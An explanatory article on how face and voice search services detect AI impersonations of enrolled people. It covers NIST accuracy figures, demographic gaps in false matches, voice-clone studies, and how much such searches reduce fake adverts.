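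False alerts vary a lot between clients, which the averages don't show. Someone with unusual features may never get one, while someone whose look-alike posts a video every day could get one every day. Real items also don't always show exactly one face. Many show none, a concert video may show hundreds, and a long video gives the software many frames in which a stranger might briefly resemble the client. The service could reduce these brief false matches by requiring a match in several frames.

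PimEyes says it holds 3.5 billion indexed pictures, and each search compares the customer's photograph with all of them. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search would return about 3,500 pictures of strangers. At one in a billion, it would return three or four, and at one in five billion, about half of searches would return no strangers. The customer may mistake the few strangers who remain for the person they were looking for.

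The services could settle which row of the table applies to them, but YouTube, TikTok, Loti and PimEyes do not appear to have published their thresholds. A threshold alone would not help much, because the same score can mean different things in different algorithms, and often in different versions of one algorithm. It would be more useful to know the false match rate on the service's own uploads, the number of people enrolled, and the share of known fakes the search missed.

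### Why pictures on the web are harder

The mugshot results come from a cooperative setting, with an attendant, decent lighting and a person facing the camera. Grother said in his 2026 talk that a face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the gallery contains a picture of the person that isn't too old, the image has only limited quality problems, and nobody has manipulated it. A search for AI fakes fails the last condition by design, and a compressed social media clip often fails the quality condition.

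Face search used to fail almost completely when the head was turned. Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment* reports that the company's algorithm was the world's best on side-view photographs in 2020, but still missed 39% of people at an FPIR of 0.001. Grother's talk suggests that face search has improved greatly. He placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people, then searched for it with ten algorithms and several later or awkward photographs. They put him at the top of the list for a full profile, a face tilted by 55 degrees and a face in shadow.

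His remaining failures were extreme cases. With one photograph, he did not appear in the top 50 results. With another, only one algorithm found him, and it ranked him 15th. This demonstration used one man's face, so it can't give an error rate, but it suggests that a turned head alone will not hide a fake from a good search.

Small, blurry faces can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother showed that a face only 32 pixels by 24 can score highly against a stranger. Turning the head to the side also raised both the false match rate and the miss rate. So a threshold that gives one false match in a billion on good portraits may give many more on faces in the background of phone videos. If the rate rose a hundredfold, the doctor with seven false alerts a year would get about two a day.

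NIST has more direct evidence on pictures not taken with face recognition in mind. In 2021, Grother and colleagues used photographs from registered traveller kiosks to search a gallery of good portraits. The kiosks resembled cash machines, and their pictures often cut off part of the face or showed the person looking steeply down. Even the more accurate algorithms often had miss rates above 20%, compared with about 0.1% for the best algorithms in mugshot searches without a threshold.

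The kiosk result is five years old, and newer algorithms would do better. It also covers only two of the problems that web pictures have. An earlier edition of the test, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), included 2.5 million photographs by journalists and amateurs, which are closer to what a crawler would find. The six sets in the 2021 edition included no such pictures.

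Age also affects accuracy. Grother reported results for a Clearview AI algorithm from February 2024, with a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs. When the gallery picture showed a young teenager and the search picture came ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men. It was most accurate on people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60.

Ageing hardly matters for a middle-aged doctor who enrolled last month, unless a scammer builds the fake from a 20-year-old interview. It matters more in a face index, which may hold only a school photograph of someone who is now an adult. In the 2021 test, up to 18 years of ageing caused many more misses than enlarging the gallery to 12 million people.

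AI alteration adds problems that ordinary photographs don't have. Grother describes face morphing, which blends two people into one image that resembles both. A scammer who blended a famous doctor with an actor could make a face that matched either of them, or neither. Image generators can also invent a face, which could happen to resemble an enrolled person. NIST separately tests whether software can spot a morph, but that test does not measure how often a search for the victim would still find the morph.

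Critics have long complained that NIST's pictures are too good. Canmetin and colleagues called them "overly ideal compared to real world conditions". NIST accepts that it doesn't hold every kind of bad picture, but replies that even excellent portraits produce false matches at high rates for some groups. It agrees that poor quality raises the miss rate. In slides from December 2025, it added that poor quality may raise or lower the number of false matches, depending on the algorithm.

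NIST's reply is a good defence of its tests, because they do reveal real errors, but it is little help to people who want to know how well a web search performs. Web pictures will cause more misses. They may also cause more false matches, by an amount that varies from one algorithm to another. A service could measure these effects by searching its own uploads for volunteers, if it already knows which uploads they appear in. YouTube has more than enough video to do so.

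### What the client's review can fix

YouTube and Loti avoid much of this problem by having the client look at the matches before anything happens. If a match is wrong, the client only has to glance at it, and the stranger's video stays up.

People are also unusually good at telling whether a picture shows them. Grother says that humans may do better than software with people they know well, with twins and siblings, and when ruling somebody out because of a small feature. A client checking pictures of their own face has all of these advantages, and Sholas could tell without software that the man in the lab coat wasn't him.

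Checking matches is harder for a reviewer who doesn't know the client. Grother cites a 2015 study by White and colleagues of people who use face recognition software, and concludes that judging unfamiliar faces is hard. Police arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after face searches wrongly pointed to them, even though officers were supposed to check the results. An agent who has worked with one actor for ten years will probably do well. An assistant who handles matches for 50 clients, or a stranger who looks at PimEyes results, is in a position closer to that of the police.

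If a client needs five seconds to judge each alert, reviewing 100 false alerts a day takes about eight minutes, which adds up to 50 hours a year. At 3,000 a day, it takes more than four hours every day. At a false match rate of one in a billion, it takes three minutes a year. Clients also have to look through the correct matches, which include their genuine videos, to decide whether any are AI-made. Each false alert also shows a bystander's picture to somebody who had no reason to see it.

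People who have clicked through hundreds of matches showing strangers will probably start to skim, and may then miss a fake. A service can reduce this risk by listing the highest-scoring matches first, or by letting clients sort matches by audience size, as YouTube does. Sorting by audience puts a scam with a million views ahead of a stranger's home video.

Clients cannot catch a fake that scored below the threshold, because they never see it. Police can get around this problem by lowering the threshold. In Grother's example, based on Clearview AI, a search with a threshold of 45 returns nothing, so the investigator lowers it to 42, gets two leads and checks them one at a time. YouTube or Loti could offer something similar, with a strict threshold for everyday use and a looser one for clients who already know that a fake is spreading. Only clients who chose the wider search would have to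 check its extra false alerts, though it would also show them more strangers.

Automatic takedowns remove the protection that review gives. For the celebrity with five fakes and 100 false alerts a day, a service that acted on every alert without asking would send 20 mistaken takedown requests for every correct one.

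## Who bears the errors?

Most face recognition algorithms produce more false matches for women and people born in East Asia or Africa than for other people. Engineers call a difference in error rates between groups, such as by sex, age or region of birth, a demographic differential. Its size depends heavily on the algorithm. In a watchlist scan, an enrolled person from an affected group has more strangers' videos to review. A bystander from that group is more likely to have their video flagged by the software and to have somebody ask the platform to remove it.

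### How NIST compares groups

NIST measures this gap directly in one-to-many searches. Its gallery holds 727,975 border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 adults. NIST searches it with 858,098 higher-quality portraits, mostly of the kind people submit with a visa application.

NIST sorts people into eight groups by sex and four regions of birth. It has no data on ethnicity, so it uses country of birth and picks countries with little recent migration from other continents. This makes the groups fairly distinct, but the results may not apply to Black Americans, Latin Americans or people of mixed ancestry.

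| Region of birth | Women in the gallery | Men in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 94,115 | 61,147 |
| South Asia | 63,412 | 64,094 |
| East Europe | 27,994 | 17,188 |
| West Africa | 10,675 | 12,163 |

NIST sets one threshold per algorithm for everybody, chosen so that one in 500 searches for East European women who aren't in the gallery returns a match (an FPIR of 0.2%). It then counts how often such searches return a match for the other seven groups at the same threshold.

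With one algorithm, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women was roughly 40%, about 200 times the rate for East European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. NIST does not name the algorithms beside these figures, but its chart of false matches for 38 algorithms suggests that the first is recognito_001 and the second is one of two submissions from Idemia.

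Most of the 38 fall in between. With Clearview AI's algorithm, about one in 16 searches for East Asian women who were not in the database returned a false match, roughly 30 times the rate for East European women. All these results come from good portraits, so bad lighting or blur can't explain them.

### Why one threshold treats groups differently

Part of the gap comes from the algorithm. If it gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one region than to pairs from another, more pairs from the first region will reach a fixed threshold. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* suggests that this can happen when a developer trains the model on too few pictures of a group, because the model then learns fewer of the details that distinguish people within it.

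A small shift in scores can cause a large gap in errors. Suppose pairs of strangers from region A score 0.30 on average and pairs from region B score 0.40, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a threshold of 0.70, about one pair in 32,000 from region A would match, compared with one in 740 from region B, a 43-fold difference.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 would cut the rates to about one in a billion for region A and one in 3.5 million for region B. Both groups would face far fewer errors, but the relative gap between them would grow to about 290-fold. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the example shows why a search of the whole web, which needs a very strict threshold, could have a large relative gap even when errors are rare.

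The rest of the gap comes from the makeup of the gallery. Most false matches in NIST's test pair people of the same sex and region, so a woman born in East Asia is mainly at risk of being falsely matched to other East Asian women. The gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, so even an algorithm that told individuals apart equally well within every group would give East Asian women about 3.4 times the FPIR of East European women.

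So the make-up of the gallery could account for most of the threefold gap of the more even algorithm, but for only a factor of 3.4 in the 200-fold gap. The remaining factor of about 60 comes from the algorithm itself.

The make-up of the gallery can also hide part of the gap in error rates between groups. One algorithm's false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 19 times as high for West African women as for East European women, although the gallery held fewer than half as many West African women. Per comparison, the false positive rate was about 50 times as high.

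NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* combines the two causes in one formula. For a person from group *i*, the FPIR is approximately

FPIR*ᵢ* = FMR*ᵢ*₁ × *n*₁ + FMR*ᵢ*₂ × *n*₂ + …

Here *n*₁ is the number of gallery entries from group 1, and FMR*ᵢ*₁ is the rate at which people from group *i* falsely match people from group 1. This formula extends the single-group formula for gallery size and has the same limits.

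NIST's slides apply it to an invented gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women and one in 10 million between men, and men and women never match each other. The FPIR is 20% for women and 0.8% for men. If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who aren't in the gallery, it gets about 200 false matches for the women and eight for the men, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

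For this reason, NIST warns against applying its FPIR figures to other galleries. The figures allow a fair comparison of algorithms on one set of pictures, but they can't predict the rate on YouTube, where the mix of enrolled people is different and the uploads come from all over the world.

### Two summary numbers

Eight error rates per algorithm are hard to compare across dozens of algorithms, so NIST also publishes two summary measures. An international testing standard now requires both. One divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income and wealth. It is 0 when every group has the same error rate and approaches 1 as the errors concentrate in one group.

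If four groups have FPIRs of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.8%, their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is 0.2%, and the ratio of the worst rate to that mean is 4. The ordinary average is higher, at 0.3%, because the worst rate pulls it up, so using it would lower the ratio to 2.7.

The Gini coefficient is based on the difference in rates between each pair of groups. The six differences average about 0.37 percentage points. Dividing that by the average rate of 0.3%, and then by two to keep the result between 0 and 1, gives about 0.61.

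Neither number measures how many errors people suffer. If all four rates were ten times higher, with 8% of the worst group's searches returning a stranger, the ratio would still be 4 and the Gini coefficient 0.61. An algorithm that fails everybody equally can also get a perfect score on both. A ratio of 4 can mislead too, because in this example the worst group's rate is eight times the best group's. Bystanders need to know their own group's false positive rate, which a service would leave out if it published only its fairness score.

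### What has changed since 2019

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reported gaps of this kind after tests of 189 algorithms on 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

On good portraits, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. On American mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Rates were higher for women than for men, but sex made less difference than race. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which is consistent with training data causing much of the gap.

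False positives were also more common among children and the elderly. In his 2026 talk, Grother gave the example of a 2023 algorithm for one-to-one checks by the company Innovatrics. At a threshold meant to let through about one pair of strangers in 33,000, it wrongly matched one pair in 72 among Nigerian women over 65 and one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35.

NIST's newer one-to-many test covers only adults, but YouTube's scan also checks children's faces. Children may be falsely matched less often than the 2019 result suggests, because YouTube enrols only adults and small children rarely look much like adults. This protects older teenagers less, because some enrolled people are only slightly older.

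In the 2019 study, however, a few developers had submitted highly accurate one-to-many algorithms whose false positive differentials were too small to detect. NIST says that algorithms designed to keep the FPIR constant as the gallery grows also have smaller differences between groups. An operator can therefore avoid a large gap between groups through its choice of algorithm.

As of December 2025, NIST reported that some developers had reduced their differentials since 2019, but that leading algorithms still generally spread their errors unevenly. The 200-fold gap does not prove that differentials have grown, because the 2019 factors came largely from one-to-one comparisons and the newer figure comes from a gallery with unequal groups.

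The industry's main objection is that the underlying error rates are tiny. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that only four of 116 algorithms tested on American mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. It cites one algorithm whose rate for Black men was 0.025%.

This is a reasonable defence of software that unlocks a door, because each person faces a single comparison. In a search against 10,000 enrolled Black men, a false match rate of 0.025% would give a Black bystander about a 92% chance of at least one false match. An operator would set a stricter threshold for such a search, but the search would still multiply any difference between groups by the size of the gallery.

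### A gap in a working system

Britain has found a gap of this size in a system its police were already using. Officers use it to compare pictures of suspects with custody photographs on the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software.

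According to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, the FPIR at a lower threshold was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women it was 9.9%, about 25 times the rate for Black men. The police might therefore have found a useful warning in NIST's tests, even though those used a different gallery and different pictures.

An operator that knows about a gap may still not close it. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully pressed to keep using the system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. A takedown service could face similar pressure, because its paying clients notice when it misses a fake, while a bystander whose holiday video appears in a stranger's review list may never know and has no way to complain.

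Regulators can also learn of problems late. The *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm, which it says has "no statistically significant" bias, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. That is encouraging, but a test with few false matches can miss a real bias. The Home Office has also chosen an Idemia algorithm for a new national face-matching service.

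### What a tenfold gap costs

A tenfold gap is modest by these standards. Suppose two groups each supply 20 million of the faces a video platform checks every day, and 200,000 people from each group have enrolled. The false match rate is one in a billion within group A and one in 100 million within group B, and false matches between the groups are rare enough to ignore. Suppose also that reviewers mistakenly approve one false match in 100 and send a removal request.

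| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' videos each enrolled person reviews per year | 7 | 73 |
| False matches per million bystander videos | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wrongful removal requests per million bystander videos | 2 | 20 |

At five seconds per video, an enrolled person in group B would spend only about six minutes a year checking 73 false alerts. If the platform used a threshold 100 times looser, the same person would get 7,300 false alerts a year and spend about ten hours checking them, compared with one hour for an enrolled person in group A. People in group B would then be more likely to give up on the tool and lose its protection.

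The difference is more serious for bystanders, because they get no benefit from the search. A woman in group B who posts 100 videos of herself in a year would have about an 18% chance of at least one false match, against 2% in group A. In practice, false matches would be less evenly spread, because the software compares the same face with the same enrolled look-alike each time. A few people would have video after video flagged, and most would have none.

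The last row of the table assumes that reviewers are equally careful with both groups. People may do worse with faces from a group they seldom see. Grother lists this among the situations where software is far better than humans at comparing strangers. If an agent's assistant finds it harder to tell people in group B apart, the software and the assistant will make mistakes about the same people, and the gap in wrongful requests could be more than tenfold. Clients who check their own matches largely avoid this problem.

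The risk to bystanders also depends on who enrols. If only 20,000 people from group B had enrolled, bystanders from both groups would face the same risk, because the smaller gallery would offset the algorithm's lower accuracy for group B. Each person in group B who enrols for protection makes a false match slightly more likely for bystanders who resemble them. Opening the tool to all adults therefore shares its benefits more fairly, but makes the distribution of errors less fair if the algorithm is less accurate for some groups.

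Anyone who searches a face index sees the difference immediately. Suppose PimEyes holds 500 million pictures of people from each group. At the same false match rates, a search for someone in group A would return a stranger's picture about half the time, while a search for someone in group B would return about five strangers' pictures.

NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. This protects bystanders in group B, but the software then misses more fakes of people in every group. Choosing an algorithm with a small gap in false positive rates between groups avoids most of that trade-off.

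Unlike most systems, a watchlist service could also set a separate threshold for each enrolled person. NIST explains that operators use a single threshold because the software usually can't adjust to whoever is in the new picture, but YouTube and Loti know whom they are looking for. They could compare each enrolled person's template with a large test set of strangers, then choose a threshold that gives an acceptable number of false matches. People whose faces often match strangers would get a stricter threshold, and the service would not have to guess any bystander's ethnicity. Neither company appears to have said whether it does this.

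### Shops, arrests and removal requests

The best-known harms from false matches come from shops and police work. The US Federal Trade Commission's case against Rite Aid, the pharmacy chain it banned from facial surveillance in 2023, is the closest to a watchlist scan. Rite Aid compared customers with a gallery of people it suspected of shoplifting or other offences. The commission said staff followed, searched and publicly accused customers because of false matches. It also said false matches were more likely in shops in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group.

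The wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, both Black men, did more harm. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and Parks spent ten days in jail.

The differentials in NIST's test don't fully explain the arrests. Police often search without a threshold, so every search returns the same number of candidates, whatever the suspect's race. Grother and colleagues note that differences in false positive rates are then immaterial and the outcome depends on the people who review the list. When the culprit isn't in the gallery, the most similar stranger can look like a very convincing match.

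Rite Aid's case applies fairly well to scanning videos against a watchlist. Both systems check huge numbers of people who have done nothing wrong, and NIST says uneven false positives in a watchlist harm bystanders. The consequences are much milder for an uploader, though, who isn't searched or detained. They might lose a video to a mistaken removal request until the platform reviews it, and YouTube's likeness claims don't count as strikes. The client has also usually checked the video first, whereas shop staff had to judge strangers.

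Even a temporary wrongful removal can do damage. A small trader could lose a weekend's sales while a product video is offline, and footage of a protest may be of little interest a week later. A removal request also implies that the uploader has faked somebody's face, an unpleasant accusation to have to disprove. These harms would fall more often on groups with higher false match rates.

The arrests are a better guide to what could go wrong with PimEyes, because its customers review candidate matches much as detectives do. Someone trying to identify the man behind a scam could settle on an innocent look-alike and contact his employer. The look-alike would have no removal notice to dispute and might not learn why his employer was contacted.

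## Can a cloned voice be found the same way?

A service can search for a voice much as it searches for a face, but public tests suggest that voice search makes many more mistakes when thousands of people enrol. It can also miss a cloned voice that convinces listeners but scores too low to match the person it imitates. Even so, YouTube and Loti both offer or plan some form of voice search.

### From sound to template

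Speaker recognition software first cuts a recording into short, overlapping slices. In *VoxBlink2*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used slices of 25 milliseconds, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measured the energy in 80 frequency bands in each. A five-second clip yields about 40,000 measurements. A neural network turns these into features and summarises them over the whole clip to produce the template. One of the models that Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero (2023) tested in *VoxWatch* produces templates of 256 numbers. As with faces, developers train the network to give two clips of one person similar templates, even if the words differ.

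A voice search of the web can use only the audio that the uploader posted, whereas a bank checking a caller's voice can ask the caller to keep talking if the score is borderline.

### What happens as more people enrol

Peri and colleagues stored 30 seconds of speech for each enrolled person and searched with five-second clips. They set the threshold so that the software missed 5% of the enrolled people's clips. With 50 people in the gallery, one model falsely matched 2.4% of strangers' clips. With 500 people, it falsely matched 16.1%, somewhat less than the 22% that the gallery formula gives. A stronger model falsely matched 3.7% of strangers' clips with 1,210 people in the gallery.

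The largest public test of this kind appears to be by Lin and colleagues, who used a gallery of 6,000 people from YouTube videos. The table shows their results with five stored clips per person. The last column is a rough conversion for a service that checks 100 million new voices a day.

| Strangers' clips that matched somebody (FPIR) | Enrolled people's clips missed (FNIR) | False alerts per client per day |
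|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 75% | 17 |
| 1% | 13% | 170 |
| 10% | 6% | 1,800 |

A client of such a service would get 17 false alerts a day and still miss three-quarters of the real matches. The voice model was a mid-sized one from 2024, and better ones exist. Lin and colleagues also ran a face recognition model on the same videos, and it did about as well as the voice model with 6,000 people, so the test itself may be part of the difficulty. They drew the test from a cleaned subset of a larger dataset, and when they checked a sample of the larger dataset, only 72% of the labels were right.

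No public test of voice search approaches the scale of the web. NIST tests face search on a gallery of 12 million, but its 2024 speaker recognition evaluation tested whether pairs of recordings came from the same person. According to *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (2025), the evaluation compared phone calls with the sound from videos, sometimes in different languages.

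### Short clips, noisy rooms and other languages

Researchers usually measure a speaker model by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and misses are equally common. Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *OpenSVBench* that a recent model reached 0.14% on VoxCeleb, a standard set of English-language celebrity clips. They tested 18 public models on nine million pairs of recordings covering 11 kinds of difficulty. The best, from the same family as the 0.14% model, averaged 9.96%. That average gives whispering and heavy crosstalk as much weight as ordinary media speech, so it probably overstates the error rate for a typical YouTube video.

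Voice matching is much less accurate on very short clips. On VoxCeleb recordings, the average error fell from 31.2% with half a second of speech to 4.7% with three seconds. Peri and colleagues found little further gain beyond 30 seconds. A supplement advert usually has plenty of speech, but a fake insult spliced into a real interview may last only a second or two.

The software is also less accurate when several people talk at once. In one set of meeting recordings, the average error rose from 4.8% with light overlap to 17.6% with heavy overlap. Shangguan and colleagues have no separate category for background music, which is common in online videos and probably also reduces accuracy. The hardest category compared a person's voice across different genres of recording, where even the strongest models had error rates of 26% to 27%.

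Language matters because a clone can speak languages its victim doesn't. *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (2026) reports that one model's error ranged from 0.75% in the easiest condition to 5.18% in the hardest, where it had to match one person across two languages and tell apart strangers who shared a language. Phone audio is also a problem because calls carry a narrower range of frequencies than the video sound used in most research. A fake "leaked phone call" from a politician would therefore be harder to match, even though it circulates on the open web.

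A search also has to work out who is speaking when. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence*, split long recordings into stretches with one speaker each, then compared four-second windows of speech with every enrolled person. They tested this on the benchmark from *Who Spoke When in Multi-Conversation* (2026), which has 300 recordings with 8 to 30 speakers each. With 150 people enrolled and 1% of strangers' segments wrongly matched to an enrolled person, their best method correctly named 91.1% of enrolled people's segments. In real Korean meetings with only 53 people enrolled, the best figure was 87.7%.

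Heo and colleagues also noticed that two clips score higher when they come from the same or a similar session, because the template captures some characteristics of the microphone and the room. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, measured this effect using 1,168 Japanese voice actors. The best combination of models named the wrong actor for 2.6% of clips. When the software could match a clip only to a different recording of the same actor, the error rate was 13%. Tests that draw both clips from one session therefore make voice search look more accurate than it is.

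### Good clones and poor clones

Most research on cloned voices comes from bank security, where a match between a clone and its target counts as a failure, but a service that looks for clones is trying to find such matches.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three free systems, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. They set the match threshold so that one in 10,000 comparisons between different real people would match. The speaker model accepted 82.7% of the clones from the best system and 43.1% from the worst, so a search at that threshold would have missed 17% to 57% of the clones, depending on the system. The clones' average similarity scores were 0.56 to 0.68, compared with a typical 0.6 to 0.8 for two genuine clips of one person.

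A web search could not use that threshold. With 100 million new voices a day, one false match in 10,000 comparisons would give each client 10,000 false alerts daily. A stricter threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more clones. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) shows how steep this trade-off can be, using voices made by adjusting a speech generator's settings until it resembled a chosen speaker. A speaker model accepted 89.1% of these voices when it let through 5% of real strangers, but only 51.7% when it let through 1%.

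Better cloning should make the search easier, as Loti's chief executive argued about faces. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) describes a cloning model whose output scored about as close to the target as real recordings did. The search could miss a mediocre clone that listeners still accept. Kato cites a preliminary experiment by Hayashi and colleagues with 798 regular viewers of a performer who appears online as an animated character. When they heard that performer's voice and someone else's, 56% thought both belonged to the same person. Speaker models easily told the two voices apart. Fans of a doctor or a politician might likewise accept a clone that the software misses.

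Kato's main experiment tested both failures together by comparing clones of enrolled actors with a gallery of about 1,100 actors. It used one speaker model trained on English celebrity interviews and another trained on Japanese voice actors. The table gives the results for clones from Seed-VC, which converts one person's speech into another's voice. The looser threshold is the equal-error point for real speech, and the stricter one wrongly matches about 1% of pairs of different real speakers.

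| Speaker model | Threshold | Clones that matched their target | Clones that matched a wrong actor best |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Looser | 68% | 19% |
| English | Stricter | 14% | 0.3% |
| Japanese actors | Looser | 82% | 1.5% |
| Japanese actors | Stricter | 57% | 0% |

Kato made the clones partly from the same audio as the stored templates, which made them easier to match. Even so, 18% to 32% fell below the looser threshold. A web search would need a far stricter threshold than either of Kato's, and would presumably find fewer clones. But voice actors are close to a worst case, because they train their voices and perform many characters. Kato found them 1.7 to 4.3 times harder to tell apart than members of the public. Kato also tested a bare threshold, which a careful service would improve on.

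The choice of model made the most difference. The English model also had a fourfold gap in errors between male and female actors, which disappeared with the Japanese model.

Faithful clones score low because the templates of synthetic speech are some distance from those of real speech, so a threshold set on real recordings is wrong for clones. Kato found that the templates still hold the speaker's identity, because the clone most similar to any given clone was another clone of the same person 96% to 99% of the time. A service could try cloning each enrolled person's voice itself and storing a template of the clone beside the real one. The distance varies between cloning systems, so the service would have to repeat this as new ones appear.

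### Natural doubles, invented voices and impressionists

Kato cloned the voices of 65 freelance actors who were not in the gallery, so every match was false. With the English model, about half of the clones matched an enrolled actor at the looser threshold. So did 49% of the freelancers' real recordings, so most of these errors came from resemblance between the voices rather than from cloning. With the Japanese model, 14% to 18% of the clones and 17.5% of the real recordings matched.

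An AI voice can also resemble a person whom nobody tried to copy. Kato generated 60 voices from written descriptions, and 12% to 17% matched an enrolled actor, depending on which of two models did the matching. An innocent uploader would wrongly appear to have cloned someone, because the voice matches and the audio is AI-generated. The two models never flagged the same invented voice, so a service could reduce these errors by requiring two models to agree, but it would miss more real clones.

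None of these studies tested human impressionists. The closest evidence is an experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues, cited by Kato, in which ten voice actors each performed five characters. The equal error rate was 2.6% when both clips used the same style and 25.1% when the styles differed. A skilled performer can evidently sound very different from their own voice template, but that doesn't mean they can match someone else's.

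If an impressionist's voice did match the enrolled person's, the recording would not be an AI fake, and the uploader could dispute a claim on that ground. Software can't always tell whether a voice is AI-generated. Hong and colleagues' detector of AI speech had an equal error rate of 0.83% on the cloning systems used in its training and 24.84% on eight newer ones.

### What YouTube and Loti do with voices

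In September 2026 YouTube announced that it will add a speaking-voice check to face matching, as Macdonald reported in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (2026). Rijo still described the tool as face matching in mid-November, so the voice check may not have reached users. People who enrol already agree to let YouTube process the audio of their own videos, and YouTube may later ask them for a voice sample, according to its help page.

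A voice model too weak to search the web can still sort face matches, so it makes sense to use voice as an extra layer. Suppose a face search gives a celebrity 100 false alerts a day. A voice check that accepts 1% of strangers would leave about one. But if YouTube hid every video that failed the check, it would also hide fakes with poor voice clones. In Kato's test, 43% to 86% of Seed-VC clones failed at that setting. The Sholas advert would be hidden too, since the voice in it didn't sound like him. It would be safer to list matches that pass both checks first and keep the others further down. YouTube does not appear to have explained how it will combine face and voice checks.

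An extra check on face matches also does not detect a cloned voice over stock footage. YouTube leaves people to report those videos through its privacy complaint form.

YouTube's new tool for singers searches for voices directly. Diab writes that when it finds a match, the artist can request removal or leave the imitation up. Recording artists suit this kind of search because their catalogues contain hours of clean singing from which to build a template.

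Loti AI's policy allows it to compare a customer's voice with real or synthesised recordings online, but its consumer app collects only faces, so ordinary subscribers get no voice search. The policy's warning about inaccurate matches covers only faces, although the public evidence on voice matching is weaker.

### Listening to everyone

Finding one person's voice, like finding a face, requires measuring everyone else's too. Heo and colleagues used four-second windows starting every 1.5 seconds, which would produce about 400 templates from a ten-minute conversation.

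A voice scan usually covers fewer people per video than a face scan. A concert clip may show hundreds of faces, but its audio rarely contains more than a few voices that can be told apart. However, a voice scan can find many people a face scan can't, such as the person holding the camera, a caller to a radio programme or a witness whose face the broadcaster has blurred. People who want to stay anonymous online often hide their face but use their own voice. A stored index of voices could link an anonymous podcast to a named interview, and an operator who also had transcripts could list what that person had said elsewhere.

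The high error rates would make such an index less reliable for identifying people, but they would also lead it to name the wrong person more often. A watchlist scan that deletes unmatched voices avoids most of this danger. YouTube's promise of immediate deletion refers to faces. On its help page, YouTube adds that it doesn't store data on individuals who "appear" in the videos it scans, and it should say whether that includes people who are only heard.

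## How much impersonation does the search stop?

Under fairly generous assumptions, a face search stops about a fifth of the fakes of enrolled people and a much smaller share of all AI impersonation. For a search to get rid of a fake, the service must scan the site where it appears and match the face. The enrolled person must then recognise the video as a fake and report it, the site must take it down, and nobody must post it again. The companies publish figures for only a few of these steps, so the estimate relies on assumptions for the rest.

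### One fake advert, step by step

Suppose scammers make adverts in which a well-known doctor recommends a supplement, and the doctor has enrolled in a watchlist scan. The table follows 1,000 such adverts. All the rates are assumptions, and each applies only to the adverts left in the row above.

| Step | Assumed share | Adverts left |
|---|---|---|
| Scammers post the adverts | | 1,000 |
| The service scans the site | 50% | 500 |
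| The software matches the face | 90% | 450 |
| The doctor recognises the advert as a fake | 95% | 428 |
| The doctor reports it | 80% | 342 |
| The site removes it | 80% | 274 |
| Nobody reposts it | 70% | 192 |

Although most of these rates are fairly high, 808 of the 1,000 adverts stay online or come back. The 90% for matching is a guess that falls between NIST's results on good portraits and its results on badly framed kiosk pictures. If the software matched 99% of the faces, the number of adverts removed for good would rise only from 192 to 211. Scanning every site instead of half of them would raise that number to 383.

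The last row slightly understates the search's benefit. The scan also checks reposts on the same platform, so the doctor can have them removed by filing another report. The search misses reposts on sites that nobody scans. A platform could also block exact copies of a removed file without searching for faces.

The example also overstates how much impersonation the search stops, because it covers only people who have enrolled. If one in ten of the people scammers impersonate had enrolled, the search would stop about 2% of all such adverts.

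### A matching face does not show that a video is fake

A face search returns the doctor's genuine interviews and talks along with the fakes, and YouTube says it can't remove genuine footage under its privacy rules. Someone therefore has to separate the fakes from the real clips before the search is useful.

The enrolled person is often the best judge, as Sholas was, and the 95% in the table reflects this. That figure might be too low for a doctor with a dozen videos online, and is probably too high for a politician with thousands of hours of speeches, who may not remember every sentence and could miss a few altered words in a real recording.

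However, the platform can't just take the enrolled person's word. A politician could call a real but embarrassing recording a deepfake to get it taken down, and people already make false claims of this kind. If the uploader disputes the claim, a reviewer who wasn't present at the recording has to decide who is right.

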